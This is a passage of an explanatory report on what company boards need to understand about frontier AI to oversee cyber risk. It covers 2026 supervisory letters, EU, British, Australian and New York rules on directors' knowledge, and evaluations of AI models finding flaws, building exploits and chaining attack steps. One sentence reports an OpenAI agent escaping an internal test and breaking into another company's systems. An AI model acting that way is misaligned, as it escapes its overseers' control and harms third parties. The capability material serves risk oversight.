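# What Boards Must Understand About Frontier AI to Oversee Cyber Risk and Investment

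## Why are supervisors asking boards to understand frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. By 2026 the best of them could find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and similar firms, responded by writing to the firms' leaders. They wanted directors to know enough about the new models to set strategy, fund defences and make managers fix known weaknesses. It is still unclear how much knowledge that takes, partly because the British and Australian authorities asked for "sufficient" understanding without defining the word.

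### Boards and the people who report to them

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. It sets strategy, appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and decides how much risk the company will accept, which is called its risk appetite. Firms usually express risk appetite as limits, such as the longest time customers may go without online payments or the number of days staff have to repair a serious flaw.

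Executive directors, such as the chief executive and the finance director, run the business as well as sitting on the board. Non-executive directors attend meetings and question the papers that managers prepare, but do not run the business. Supervisors' concern about boards' understanding applies most to non-executives, because most of what they know about the firm's computer systems comes from the executives whose work they have to check.

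In Britain and Australia both kinds of director sit on a single board. Germany uses two tiers: a management board of executives runs the company, a separate supervisory board appoints and monitors its members, and nobody may belong to both. EU law covers either arrangement with the term "management body". (A company's supervisory board has nothing to do with the state's financial supervisors, although the European Central Bank, confusingly, calls its own top supervisory committee by the same name.)

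Below the board, most financial firms divide risk control into three lines of defence. The first line is the business units, including the IT staff who install security updates. The second line is the risk and compliance function, which sets limits and checks whether the business keeps to them. The third line, internal audit, tests the work of both and reports to the board. For example, when someone finds a flaw in a payment system, IT staff repair it, the risk function checks that they did so within the time limit, and auditors later sample the records to see whether the reports were true.

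Directors who rely on risk and audit teams to sign off on AI systems may be relying on people who cannot assess them properly. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and found that many of these teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to do so.

### Supervisors, laws and expectations

A financial supervisor licenses firms, inspects them, and can order changes or seek penalties. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In Britain, the Bank of England supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) mainly oversees how firms treat customers and markets. Australia divides these roles similarly between the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments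 Commission (ASIC).

Law binds a firm directly. The main example here is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets out how financial firms must manage the risks of their information and communication technology. A supervisory expectation is less binding because it is the authority's published view of what a firm should do to comply. A firm may comply in another way, but it then has to convince its supervisor that this meets the law.

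Almost nothing that supervisors sent to firms about frontier AI in 2026 introduced new requirements. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in a footnote to their joint statement that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. ASIC (2026) told Australian firms the same about its list of steps, and APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nonetheless read the British statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. APRA also warned that it would take stronger action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. Boards may still have to do more to comply with existing rules, because a repair timetable that satisfied a supervisor in 2024 may fail the same rule now that attacks come faster.

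### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and it can expose every organisation that uses that software. An exploit is a method or piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the vendor's fix, and it protects only the organisations that install it. *When machines attack*, a survey published by the Bank for International Settlements (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), defines a zero-day as a vulnerability previously unknown to the software's vendor and the public. An attacker who finds a zero-day can exploit it before a patch exists and before organisations know they need one.

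Until recently, defenders could count on some time to fix a serious software flaw. Researchers who found one usually gave the software's maker about 90 days to prepare a patch before they published, and human experts needed days or weeks to build a reliable exploit. Frontier models can build one in minutes or hours, according to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), issued by the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

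Patching faster is difficult because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, so banks test patches before installing them. The ESRB pointed out that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws open and cutting its testing, which risks outages. The IT department cannot make that choice alone, because it depends on how much disruption the bank is willing to impose on its customers, which is for the board to decide.

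Definitions of "frontier AI" vary. The ESRB uses the term for advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2026) uses it for the most advanced generation of models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Under either definition, the models that qualify change over time. Crisanto and colleagues cite a British government estimate from July 2026 that the leading models anyone can download trailed closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months. Restricting access to a dangerous model therefore gives defenders about that much time.

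### The events of 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it generally because it considered the model too capable. Selected organisations could use it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 30 April APRA wrote to all the firms it regulates. Most of the letter dealt with firms' own use of AI, but APRA also named Mythos as a source of increased cyber threat. It reported that many boards still lacked the technical literacy to challenge management and relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. ASIC wrote to licensees on 8 May, telling them not to "wait for perfect clarity" and to show the letter to their boards. The British joint statement came on 15 May.

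On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class with added safeguards, to the general public. Three days later, according to Crisanto and colleagues, a US export control directive led the company to block users who were not US citizens, and access returned only on 1 July. A bank outside the United States that had built its defences on the model would have lost them for almost three weeks.

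On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, an intelligence partnership known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint statement to leaders in every industry. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) treated the matter as a responsibility of boards and executives, who should be confident that their controls will work during a real incident, and who should give their cyber staff authority and money. The practical steps on their list were familiar ones:

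- cut the number of systems that outsiders can reach
- patch faster
- deal with systems that no longer receive updates
- tighten control over who can log in to what
- rehearse for a breach

The agencies published no data in support of their forecast, so a director in June had to take it largely on their authority.

The ECB and the ESRB acted together on 7 July. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks, and the ESRB published a warning. Buch's letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), placed responsibility primarily with management bodies and required an action plan from each bank by 31 October. The ESRB had already raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Later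 in July, an OpenAI agent escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

On 5 August, Australia's signals intelligence agency and its directors' institute published questions for boards to put to management, including which assumptions in the firm's risk assessments frontier AI might overturn (ASD and AICD, 2026). On 27 August, APRA and ASIC reported on nine roundtables they had held in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Participants said that Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment" for many boards. In *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), the two regulators set a harder test than the April and May letters had, asking whether a firm can make decisions, keep critical operations going and recover when incidents unfold faster. They considered awareness already high and now wanted evidence of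 action.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI in a letter dated 28 August and published on 31 August. According to the FSB (2026), he considered the effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern the models raised. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes Bailey's reasoning that AI may alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, and that the danger to market confidence grows because so many firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Bailey also noted that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. He wanted firms to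 be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines, and to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, which a board has not done if it has rehearsed only for an attack on its own firm.

On 2 September the FCA published what it had learned from firms about frontier AI and cyber resilience, again without new rules or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. The company said that, given the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*).

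Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software makers were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers ran software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models, and exploited no new weaknesses.

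The two November statements seem slightly at odds, because the rise reported on the 24th had begun two months earlier. One plausible explanation is that attackers had not yet learned of most of the newly discovered flaws and were succeeding well enough with AI and old flaws that firms had not fixed. If so, a board's most pressing exposure in late 2026 was its own firm's backlog of unfixed flaws.

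In the most recent of these statements, dated 1 December, the NCSC told all organisations that the progress of frontier models changes their risk calculus (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that the NCSC issued the statement because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the government's AI Security Institute.

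Crisanto and colleagues also list responses from supervisors elsewhere, including Canada, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. For the United States, they mainly cite a speech and congressional testimony by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who stressed flexibility for banks.

### What the understanding is for

An obvious objection to all these letters is that almost every authority told firms to do what they should have been doing for years, and a board can order prompt patching without knowing anything about AI. Large financial firms also disagreed about how much had changed. Some told Crisanto and colleagues' sources that frontier AI might be a systemic threat, while others said existing risk management could cope.

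In the FCA's September review, firms that had tried the new models said they could now find flaws faster than they could respond to them. They ran short of staff to confirm which findings were real, engineers to fix the flaws and capacity to test patches. Relieving those shortages costs money, and faster patching sometimes means taking services offline. Directors have little reason to accept the expense or the outages unless they understand why last year's patching timetable has become dangerous.

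The supervisors wanted boards to use this knowledge for three tasks. One is setting direction, which includes deciding in advance how much disruption the firm will tolerate and who may shut down a system outside working hours. APRA and ASIC advised firms to treat it as a priority gap if their board would be debating such decisions for the first time during an incident.

Boards also allocate resources. Buch told management bodies to assess whether they had the budgets, staff and tools to patch faster and renew old infrastructure. The British authorities singled out systems that their makers no longer support. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief* (2026), blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

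The last task is correcting known weaknesses. Buch wanted banks to address without delay the relevant security problems that ECB inspections, reviews and a 2024 stress test had already found, because a weakness that seemed tolerable then may since have become serious. ASIC explained that attackers can now more easily combine a flaw that seems unlikely to lead to harm with several others to cause a breach. Directors need to understand this before they agree to leave a "minor" finding open for another year.

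## What do the rules require directors to know?

None of the main rules lists facts about AI that a director must know. Most predate 2026 and impose a general duty to know enough for particular decisions, such as how much disruption the firm will tolerate and how much it will spend to prevent it. The 2026 letters and statements applied these existing duties to frontier AI, so what a director must legally know still depends mostly on the older rules.

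### The European Union's two laws

The European Union put its most detailed duty in Article 5 of DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and many other financial firms since January 2025. The management body bears the ultimate responsibility for the firm's ICT risk. Staff may do the work, but the management body itself has to:

- approve the firm's digital resilience strategy, including how much ICT risk the firm will tolerate
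- set the budget for resilience, including training and staff skills, and review it periodically
- approve the plans for keeping services running and for recovering after an incident, and oversee how staff carry them out
- approve the plans for auditing the firm's technology
- approve the policy on using outside technology suppliers
- set up reporting channels through which it learns of major incidents and of important changes involving suppliers

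Article 5(4) requires members of the management body to actively maintain "sufficient knowledge and skills" to understand and assess ICT risk and its potential impact on the firm's operations, partly through regular training that matches the risk. Assessing a risk takes more than understanding it. For example, a director who can explain that attackers now exploit flaws within hours must also be able to judge whether the firm's five-day limit for emergency patches is still acceptable.

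DORA sets no syllabus, number of training hours or examination. The Florence School of Banking and Finance, an academic institute, reads Article 5(4) as requiring directors to spend time learning about DORA and about cyber risk in general. It also says boards now need to understand single points of failure and dependence on a few suppliers. This need follows from their duty to approve the supplier policy.

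Other articles of DORA indicate what papers a director will have to read. The resilience strategy must include performance indicators, risk metrics and an analysis of how much disruption the firm can tolerate. All but the smallest firms must assess the risks of their old systems at least once a year. Firms must also have a formal process for fixing critical audit findings. A director who cannot interpret a figure for overdue patches on old systems can vote for such a strategy but can hardly assess the risk in it.

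Article 20 of NIS2 sets the comparable duty for energy, transport, health care and other important sectors. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve and oversee their organisation's cyber security measures, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. Members of these bodies must take training that gives them enough knowledge to identify risks and to assess the organisation's security practices and how those practices affect its services.

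The two laws differ slightly on training. Under DORA, it is one way for directors to keep their knowledge current. NIS2 requires the training itself, so even an electricity company director who spent a career in network engineering apparently has to attend. Where both laws would cover a financial firm's management of cyber risk, DORA takes precedence.

### New York's rule and a dropped federal proposal

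New York's Department of Financial Services regulates insurers, state-chartered banks and other financial firms licensed in the state. It finalised an amendment to its cyber security rules on 1 November 2023, which, according to Carter Ledyard's *New York DFS Finalizes Amendment to its Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), introduced the term "senior governing body". This usually means the board or one of its committees. Section 500.4 of the rules requires that body to oversee cyber risk, and it breaks oversight down into four parts. The board must:

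- have sufficient understanding of cyber security to exercise oversight, which may include using advisers
- require executives to develop and maintain a security programme
- receive and review management's reports regularly
- confirm that management has given the programme sufficient resources

The department's November 2022 draft was stricter. It required boards to have "sufficient expertise or knowledge", or to take advice from people who had it. Two trade associations for large American financial firms, SIFMA and BPI (2023), called this requirement overly prescriptive and asked for "appropriate understanding" instead. They argued that boards oversee many connected risks and that their members should not have to be security practitioners as well. They also wanted the department to delete a duty to give management direction on cyber risk, which they thought would push boards into running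 the security programme.

The final rule moved much closer to the industry's position. It replaced "expertise" with "understanding" and dropped the duty to give direction. But the department kept the word "sufficient" and arguably tightened the rule by changing the role of advisers. Under the draft, a board with little knowledge of its own could comply by taking advice from people who had it. Under the final text, the board itself must have the understanding, and advisers are one way to gain it. A board that followed its consultant's recommendation without being able to explain why would have a weak case that it had complied.

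The department also explained what it means by oversight when discussing the firm's chief information security officer. "Oversight does not mean direct supervision," it wrote in a reply to comments that JD Supra quotes. The officer should at least know what others are doing and confirm that it complies with the rules, and may not simply delegate the task. A board is further from the work and cannot be expected to know as much detail, but its duty to review reports and confirm resources seems to rest on the same idea.

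At the federal level, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in March 2022 that listed companies disclose whether any of their directors had expertise in cyber security, and name those who did. The proposal would not have required companies to appoint such a director, but critics expected it to put pressure on them to do so. The SEC dropped the proposal from its final rules in July 2023, reasoning that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee cyber security without being specialists. Listed companies still have to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk.

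### Britain and Australia

In Britain, banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services, such as customer payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption the firm could allow before it caused intolerable harm. The board must approve these choices and regularly review the firm's written assessment of its own resilience. Firms had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The law firm BCLP describes 2026 as the first full year of these expectations in their "steady-state" form.

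A director who approves a 24-hour limit on payments outages needs some idea of what could stop payments for longer. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, therefore expects board members to know enough collectively to challenge senior managers on resilience.

Britain's senior managers regime also requires firms to make named individuals responsible for their main activities. In a large bank, the chief operations officer normally answers for technology. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take the steps that a person in the same position could reasonably be expected to take. The chair of the board, the chairs of its main committees and any senior independent director are senior managers too. Other non-executives are not, but the conduct rules still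 require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. It would be hard for a director to show due care in approving a tolerance that he or she did not understand, even though these duties do not mention knowledge of cyber risk.

In Australia, APRA's information security standard, CPS 234, has made boards ultimately responsible for information security since 2019. The board must ensure that the firm's security is commensurate with the size and extent of the threats to its information. If frontier AI makes attacks more frequent, a firm therefore has to improve its security to comply, even though APRA wrote the standard long before Mythos.

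CPS 230, on operational risk, took effect in July 2025. Boards must approve the firm's tolerance levels for disruption to critical operations and its business continuity plan, and must review the results of tests. Senior managers must give the board clear and comprehensive information when one of its decisions could affect the resilience of critical operations. Neither standard describes the knowledge directors need, but APRA's governance standard, CPS 510, requires them to have, collectively, the skills, knowledge and experience to understand the institution's risks. They may use outside experts to supplement their own knowledge.

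### What the 2026 documents add

In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to ensure that boards and senior management have "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks" to set strategic direction and oversee how control functions (such as risk management and compliance) deal with those risks. They also told firms to consider whether they had appropriate insurance. A British director would now find it difficult to argue that a general grasp of cyber security is enough, despite the footnote disclaiming new expectations.

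In November the same regulators gave more detail, again without changing the rules. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance clarifying how existing requirements apply to cyber security, and advised banks and insurers to take responsibility for cyber security at board level. The FCA had received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the previous 18 months. The regulators also published a set of effective practices on AI and cyber risk, which *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026) describes as non-binding and outside the consultation on the draft guidance.

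In its April letter, APRA set two minimum expectations for boards, both covering AI in general, including the firm's own use of it. Directors should understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and provide "effective challenge and oversight". They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring that includes outside suppliers and defined triggers for action when something does not operate as expected.

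The British authorities mentioned oversight, and APRA's letter adds challenge. A director may be able to oversee a risk function just by following its reports, but to challenge it, the director must be able to notice when a report is wrong or leaves something out. APRA wrote the letter after finding that many boards could not yet do this. The letter also adds the triggers. To approve one, directors must decide beforehand which reading or event would make them stop or restrict a system, which is difficult if they do not know how the system might fail.

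The ECB said almost nothing about directors' knowledge. Buch wrote that banks might need to revisit their decisions on ICT investment, resources and risk tolerance. An annex to her letter added that banks should review their risk appetite frameworks and update the metrics and thresholds in them, including those affected by more frequent patching. The management body should "actively provide appropriate direction and oversight" to keep all this consistent with the bank's strategy. Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their policies for granting new loans still reflect the changing risks. A board that did so would be treating frontier AI as a possible source of loan losses, and would have to ask how well the bank's borrowers could withstand an attack.

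The annex discusses training for employees, customers, suppliers and the staff who control ICT risk, but has no separate passage on directors. Buch did not need one, because the letter relies on DORA, whose Article 5(4) already binds every bank that received the letter. The ECB listed decisions to reconsider but did not change what directors are legally required to know.

Canada's bank and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), focused on the information boards receive. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its April bulletin, suggests giving boards and senior management "timely, actionable information" on how faster threats could affect the firm's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from attacks. This makes managers responsible for part of the board's understanding, much as CPS 230 does in Australia. This is sensible, since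 directors cannot promptly assess a change in the threat if they first hear about it at the next quarterly meeting.

OSFI's suggestion has less force than some accounts imply. Crisanto and colleagues write that OSFI "expects" firms to provide this information, but the bulletin lists it among measures that institutions "can consider". The introduction to OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* series states that the bulletins are not regulatory expectations and that firms may apply the practices at their discretion. OSFI does expect governance frameworks to deal adequately with emerging threats, as its existing guidelines require. Its 29 April email to the industry about Mythos went to the chiefs of technology, information security and risk, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. Directors would have learned of the warning only if their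 executives passed it on.

Crisanto and colleagues list board-level AI literacy among the things authorities now tend to emphasise. That describes APRA and the British authorities well. Buch and OSFI were more concerned with the decisions boards make and the information they get, and those documents set no standard of AI literacy for directors.

### What counts as "sufficient"

Five of these texts use the word "sufficient" for directors' knowledge, and each of them ties it to a purpose.

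| Text | What directors need | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 5(4) | Current knowledge and skills | Understanding and assessing ICT risk and its effect on operations |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Knowledge and skills gained in training | Identifying risks and assessing security practices and their effect on services |
| New York, section 500.4 | Understanding of cyber security, with advisers if useful | Overseeing the management of cyber risk |
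| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Understanding of frontier AI risks | Setting strategy and overseeing control functions |
| APRA | Understanding of AI and literacy in it | Setting strategy, challenging management and overseeing it |

Directors therefore know enough when their knowledge lets them do the job in the right-hand column, and the decisions in Article 5 of DORA and its counterparts show what that job involves. This test is more useful than measuring how much a director knows, because someone could explain how a language model works and still have no idea whether the firm should spend more on testing patches.

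Suppose managers ask a board to keep a 30-day limit for patching serious flaws in systems that customers reach over the internet. A director needs to know roughly how quickly attackers can now exploit a published flaw, how many such systems the firm has, what would happen if an attacker got into one, and what a shorter limit would cost and what outages it would cause. The director does not need to know how an AI model writes the exploit. But a director who still believes that attackers need several weeks will probably approve the limit, a mistake that a short briefing could have prevented.

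One way to apply the standard is to ask whether a director could name something that would change his or her mind. In the example, that might be evidence that attackers had exploited similar flaws within a day, or a test showing that the firm could patch in five days without interrupting payments. A director who cannot name anything is relying entirely on management's recommendation, regardless of training.

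The standard depends on the decisions directors make, so it changes when those decisions change. When a bank starts using AI agents to repair its own software, its board faces new questions about permissions and emergency shutdown, and the directors need to know more than they did before. The chair of the audit committee, who approves the plan for testing those agents, probably needs to know more than a colleague who mainly deals with pay.

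### Each director and the whole board

Rules on directors' knowledge can apply to each member or to the board as a group. Article 5(4) of DORA and Article 20 of NIS2 both refer to the members of the management body, so each one must meet the standard. New York's rule applies to the governing body, and CPS 510 applies to the directors collectively. EU banking law has both requirements. Each member of a bank's management body must have sufficient knowledge for the role, and the body as a whole must be able to understand the bank's activities and main risks.

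Collective knowledge allows directors to specialise. A board of twelve might include a former bank technology chief, an accountant and a lawyer, and nobody would expect the lawyer to know as much about network security as the technologist. The ECB combines this with a minimum for everyone. According to the law firm Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024), it wants all members to be sufficiently knowledgeable about ICT and security risks, and at least one non-executive to have recent practical expertise, for which it suggests five years' experience as adequate. It also expects members to train at least once a year. (The ECB takes knowledge into account when it assesses whether directors are suitable for their posts.)

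The difference matters most when a board has one expert and eleven members who defer to the expert. Such a board might pass a collective test on paper, but it would still breach DORA if the eleven could not assess ICT risk themselves, because a colleague's knowledge does not count as theirs. SIFMA and BPI raised a similar concern when they argued against requiring expertise on boards, saying that the other members might rely on "the" expert for a risk that the whole board is supposed to oversee.

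The minimum for each member must be modest, because a high one would require every director to be a specialist and make the collective rule redundant. A reasonable reading is that each director should be able to follow the expert's argument, ask about its assumptions and vote on it for reasons they could explain. The expert supplies knowledge the others lack, such as whether a supplier's claim about its patching speed is plausible.

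### Size and risk

Most of these rules also adjust to the firm. Under Article 4 of DORA, firms apply the rules on ICT risk in proportion to their size, their level of risk and the complexity of their business. Article 5(4) requires training to match the ICT risk the firm manages. APRA judges firms' handling of AI risk in proportion to their size, scale and complexity. In September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents but thought supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

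Proportionality reduces what directors must know but does not remove the duty. DORA exempts microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) from several requirements, such as having a separate control function for ICT risk, but Article 5(4) contains no such exemption. Some small investment and payment firms follow a simplified regime in place of Article 5. Article 28 of the implementing rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, still gives their management bodies overall responsibility.

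A firm's size is a poor guide to how much its board needs to understand. Attackers using automated tools have no reason to spare a firm because it is subject to lighter rules. A payment company with 40 employees may have no branches, no paper process to fall back on and a single cloud supplier, so an attack on that supplier could stop its whole business. A much larger insurer might manage for several days without its main website. The payment company's directors face fewer decisions, and they may never need to discuss how to divide a global network into segments. But when they decide something like whether to pay for a second supplier, they need to understand the risk at least as well as the insurer's board does.

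### Is the standard too vague to be fair?

Directors can reasonably complain that if a law can lead to personal consequences, they should be able to know in advance what it requires. "Sufficient" leaves that judgement to a supervisor, who may make it after a successful attack, when the danger looks obvious. The 2026 documents arguably made this worse, because authorities announced no new expectations while explaining that the threat had changed greatly. A director's knowledge could therefore become insufficient even though the rule had not changed.

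The usual reply is that a fixed syllabus would be out of date within months. A supervisor writing one in March 2026 would have left out Mythos, and one writing in May would have missed the June export controls on Fable 5. Specialist reference works also lag behind. Crisanto and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, does not yet capture some of the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous users of AI, such as letting agents run an entire attack. A syllabus would also tempt firms to treat course attendance records as proof of understanding.

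This reply works against a syllabus about AI models but is much weaker against one about governance, because the basic questions of governance change slowly. Britain's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, written for the boards of medium-sized and large organisations in every sector, is close to such a syllabus. Cyber Exchange's *New guidance published to help boards and directors* explains that the code has five principles, with training for each: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning and recovery, and assurance and oversight. None of those headings needed to change when Mythos appeared. But a director who had learned only the code would not have known in April that the firm's patching timetable had become risky. Directors need both a stable core of knowledge and regular news about the threat. Article 5(4) of DORA comes close to requiring this, because it obliges them to keep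 up to date.

Directors are also used to open-ended standards in other fields. In 2011 the Federal Court of Australia ruled against directors of the Centro property group who had approved accounts that showed more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, but the court held that approving the accounts was the directors' own responsibility and that they should have been able to read them with enough care and understanding to question the error. No statute listed the accounting knowledge they needed, so the court worked it out from the decision they had to make.

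The comparison only partly supports the supervisors' case. Accounting standards are detailed and public, and a director can learn from them what counts as short-term debt. No comparable standard sets how quickly a bank should patch a flaw that an AI model can exploit. Directors can therefore learn from the lists of duties which decisions they need to understand, but they cannot be sure how well they must understand them.

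Supervisors could narrow this gap by publishing examples, which are easier to replace than rules. The FCA has begun to do so. It does not plan to write AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), but it is developing guidance on good and poor practice. In May it invited firms to comment on what "good" looks like for AI. A director would probably learn more from a description of two boards that faced the same patching decision, one of which asked the right questions, than from another rule requiring "sufficient" knowledge.

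The remaining unfairness depends on how the law assigns blame to individuals. Under Britain's senior managers regime, the regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, so a manager who asked sensible questions and acted on the answers has a defence even if the attack succeeds. NIS2 leaves the details of directors' liability to each member state. Directors of an energy group's subsidiaries in different member states may therefore take the same training but face different consequences for the same mistake.

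## What should directors know about how AI models attack?

Most public evidence of what an attacker could do with a frontier model comes from tests. The results are easy to misread because a model that excels at one part of an attack may be poor at another.

### Finding a flaw, building an exploit and carrying out an attack

Finding a flaw means locating a mistake in software, such as code that accepts more data than the computer has set aside room for. Building an exploit means working out what to send so that the mistake helps the attacker, for example by running the attacker's own program. The research organisation Epoch AI warned in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) against confusing the two skills, since an attacker needs both.

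Even a working exploit often gets an attacker into only one machine. To complete the attack, the intruder still has to learn the layout of the network, steal passwords, move to more important machines, avoid the security team, and copy data or shut something down. For example, a flaw in a bank's careers website might let someone onto a server that holds nothing valuable. Serious harm follows only if the intruder gets from there to the payment system, and the bank has several chances to prevent that.

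Announcements often cover only one of these skills. For example, according to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. A director cannot tell from that number how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit, or how many are in the bank's own systems.

Before 2026, models could already help with separate parts of an attack, but a skilled person had to join the parts together. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue that the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight. They consider Mythos the first model to do this.

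Attacks suit AI models well because each step produces something a model can read, such as an error message or a system log, that shows at once whether the step worked. If a stolen password fails on one machine, the model can read the refusal and try something else. Defenders can use models in the same way to trace how an intruder might move through their network and close the route first.

Once a model can link the steps of an attack, a criminal group can run more attacks than its few skilled members could supervise. Companies' experience also supports ASIC's warning about combinations of minor flaws. Epoch AI reported that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, both noted that the model could build serious exploits by combining such flaws.

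### The tests of spring 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short exercises called capture-the-flag tasks. The testers plant a flaw in a system, and the model has to exploit it to retrieve hidden text. The hardest tier is for people with ten or more years' experience, and no model could complete any of its tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of these expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

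The AI Security Institute first put Mythos at 73% in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Differences in score this small do not show which model is more dangerous. A second company matched Mythos within about two weeks, which matters more because it meant a bank could not manage the risk by watching one developer.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires the model to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

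A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not given this version a new name, so a board that asks for a briefing only when a company launches a product could miss a change this large.

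Another test, ExploitGym, measures how well models build exploits. Its designers collected 898 real flaws from a browser component, the Linux operating system and other programs. They tell the model about each flaw and ask it to build a working exploit. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 15 times. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the best result rose about tenfold in two months.

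Epoch AI reports that the testers had switched off standard protections that make exploits harder to build, so fewer of the 157 exploits would work on a normally protected computer. But it also reports that the designers estimated only 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited to the required standard. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on more than a quarter of those, although its raw score was 17%.

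### Speed, cost and open models

AISI measures progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, then working out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Task length grows about sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one.

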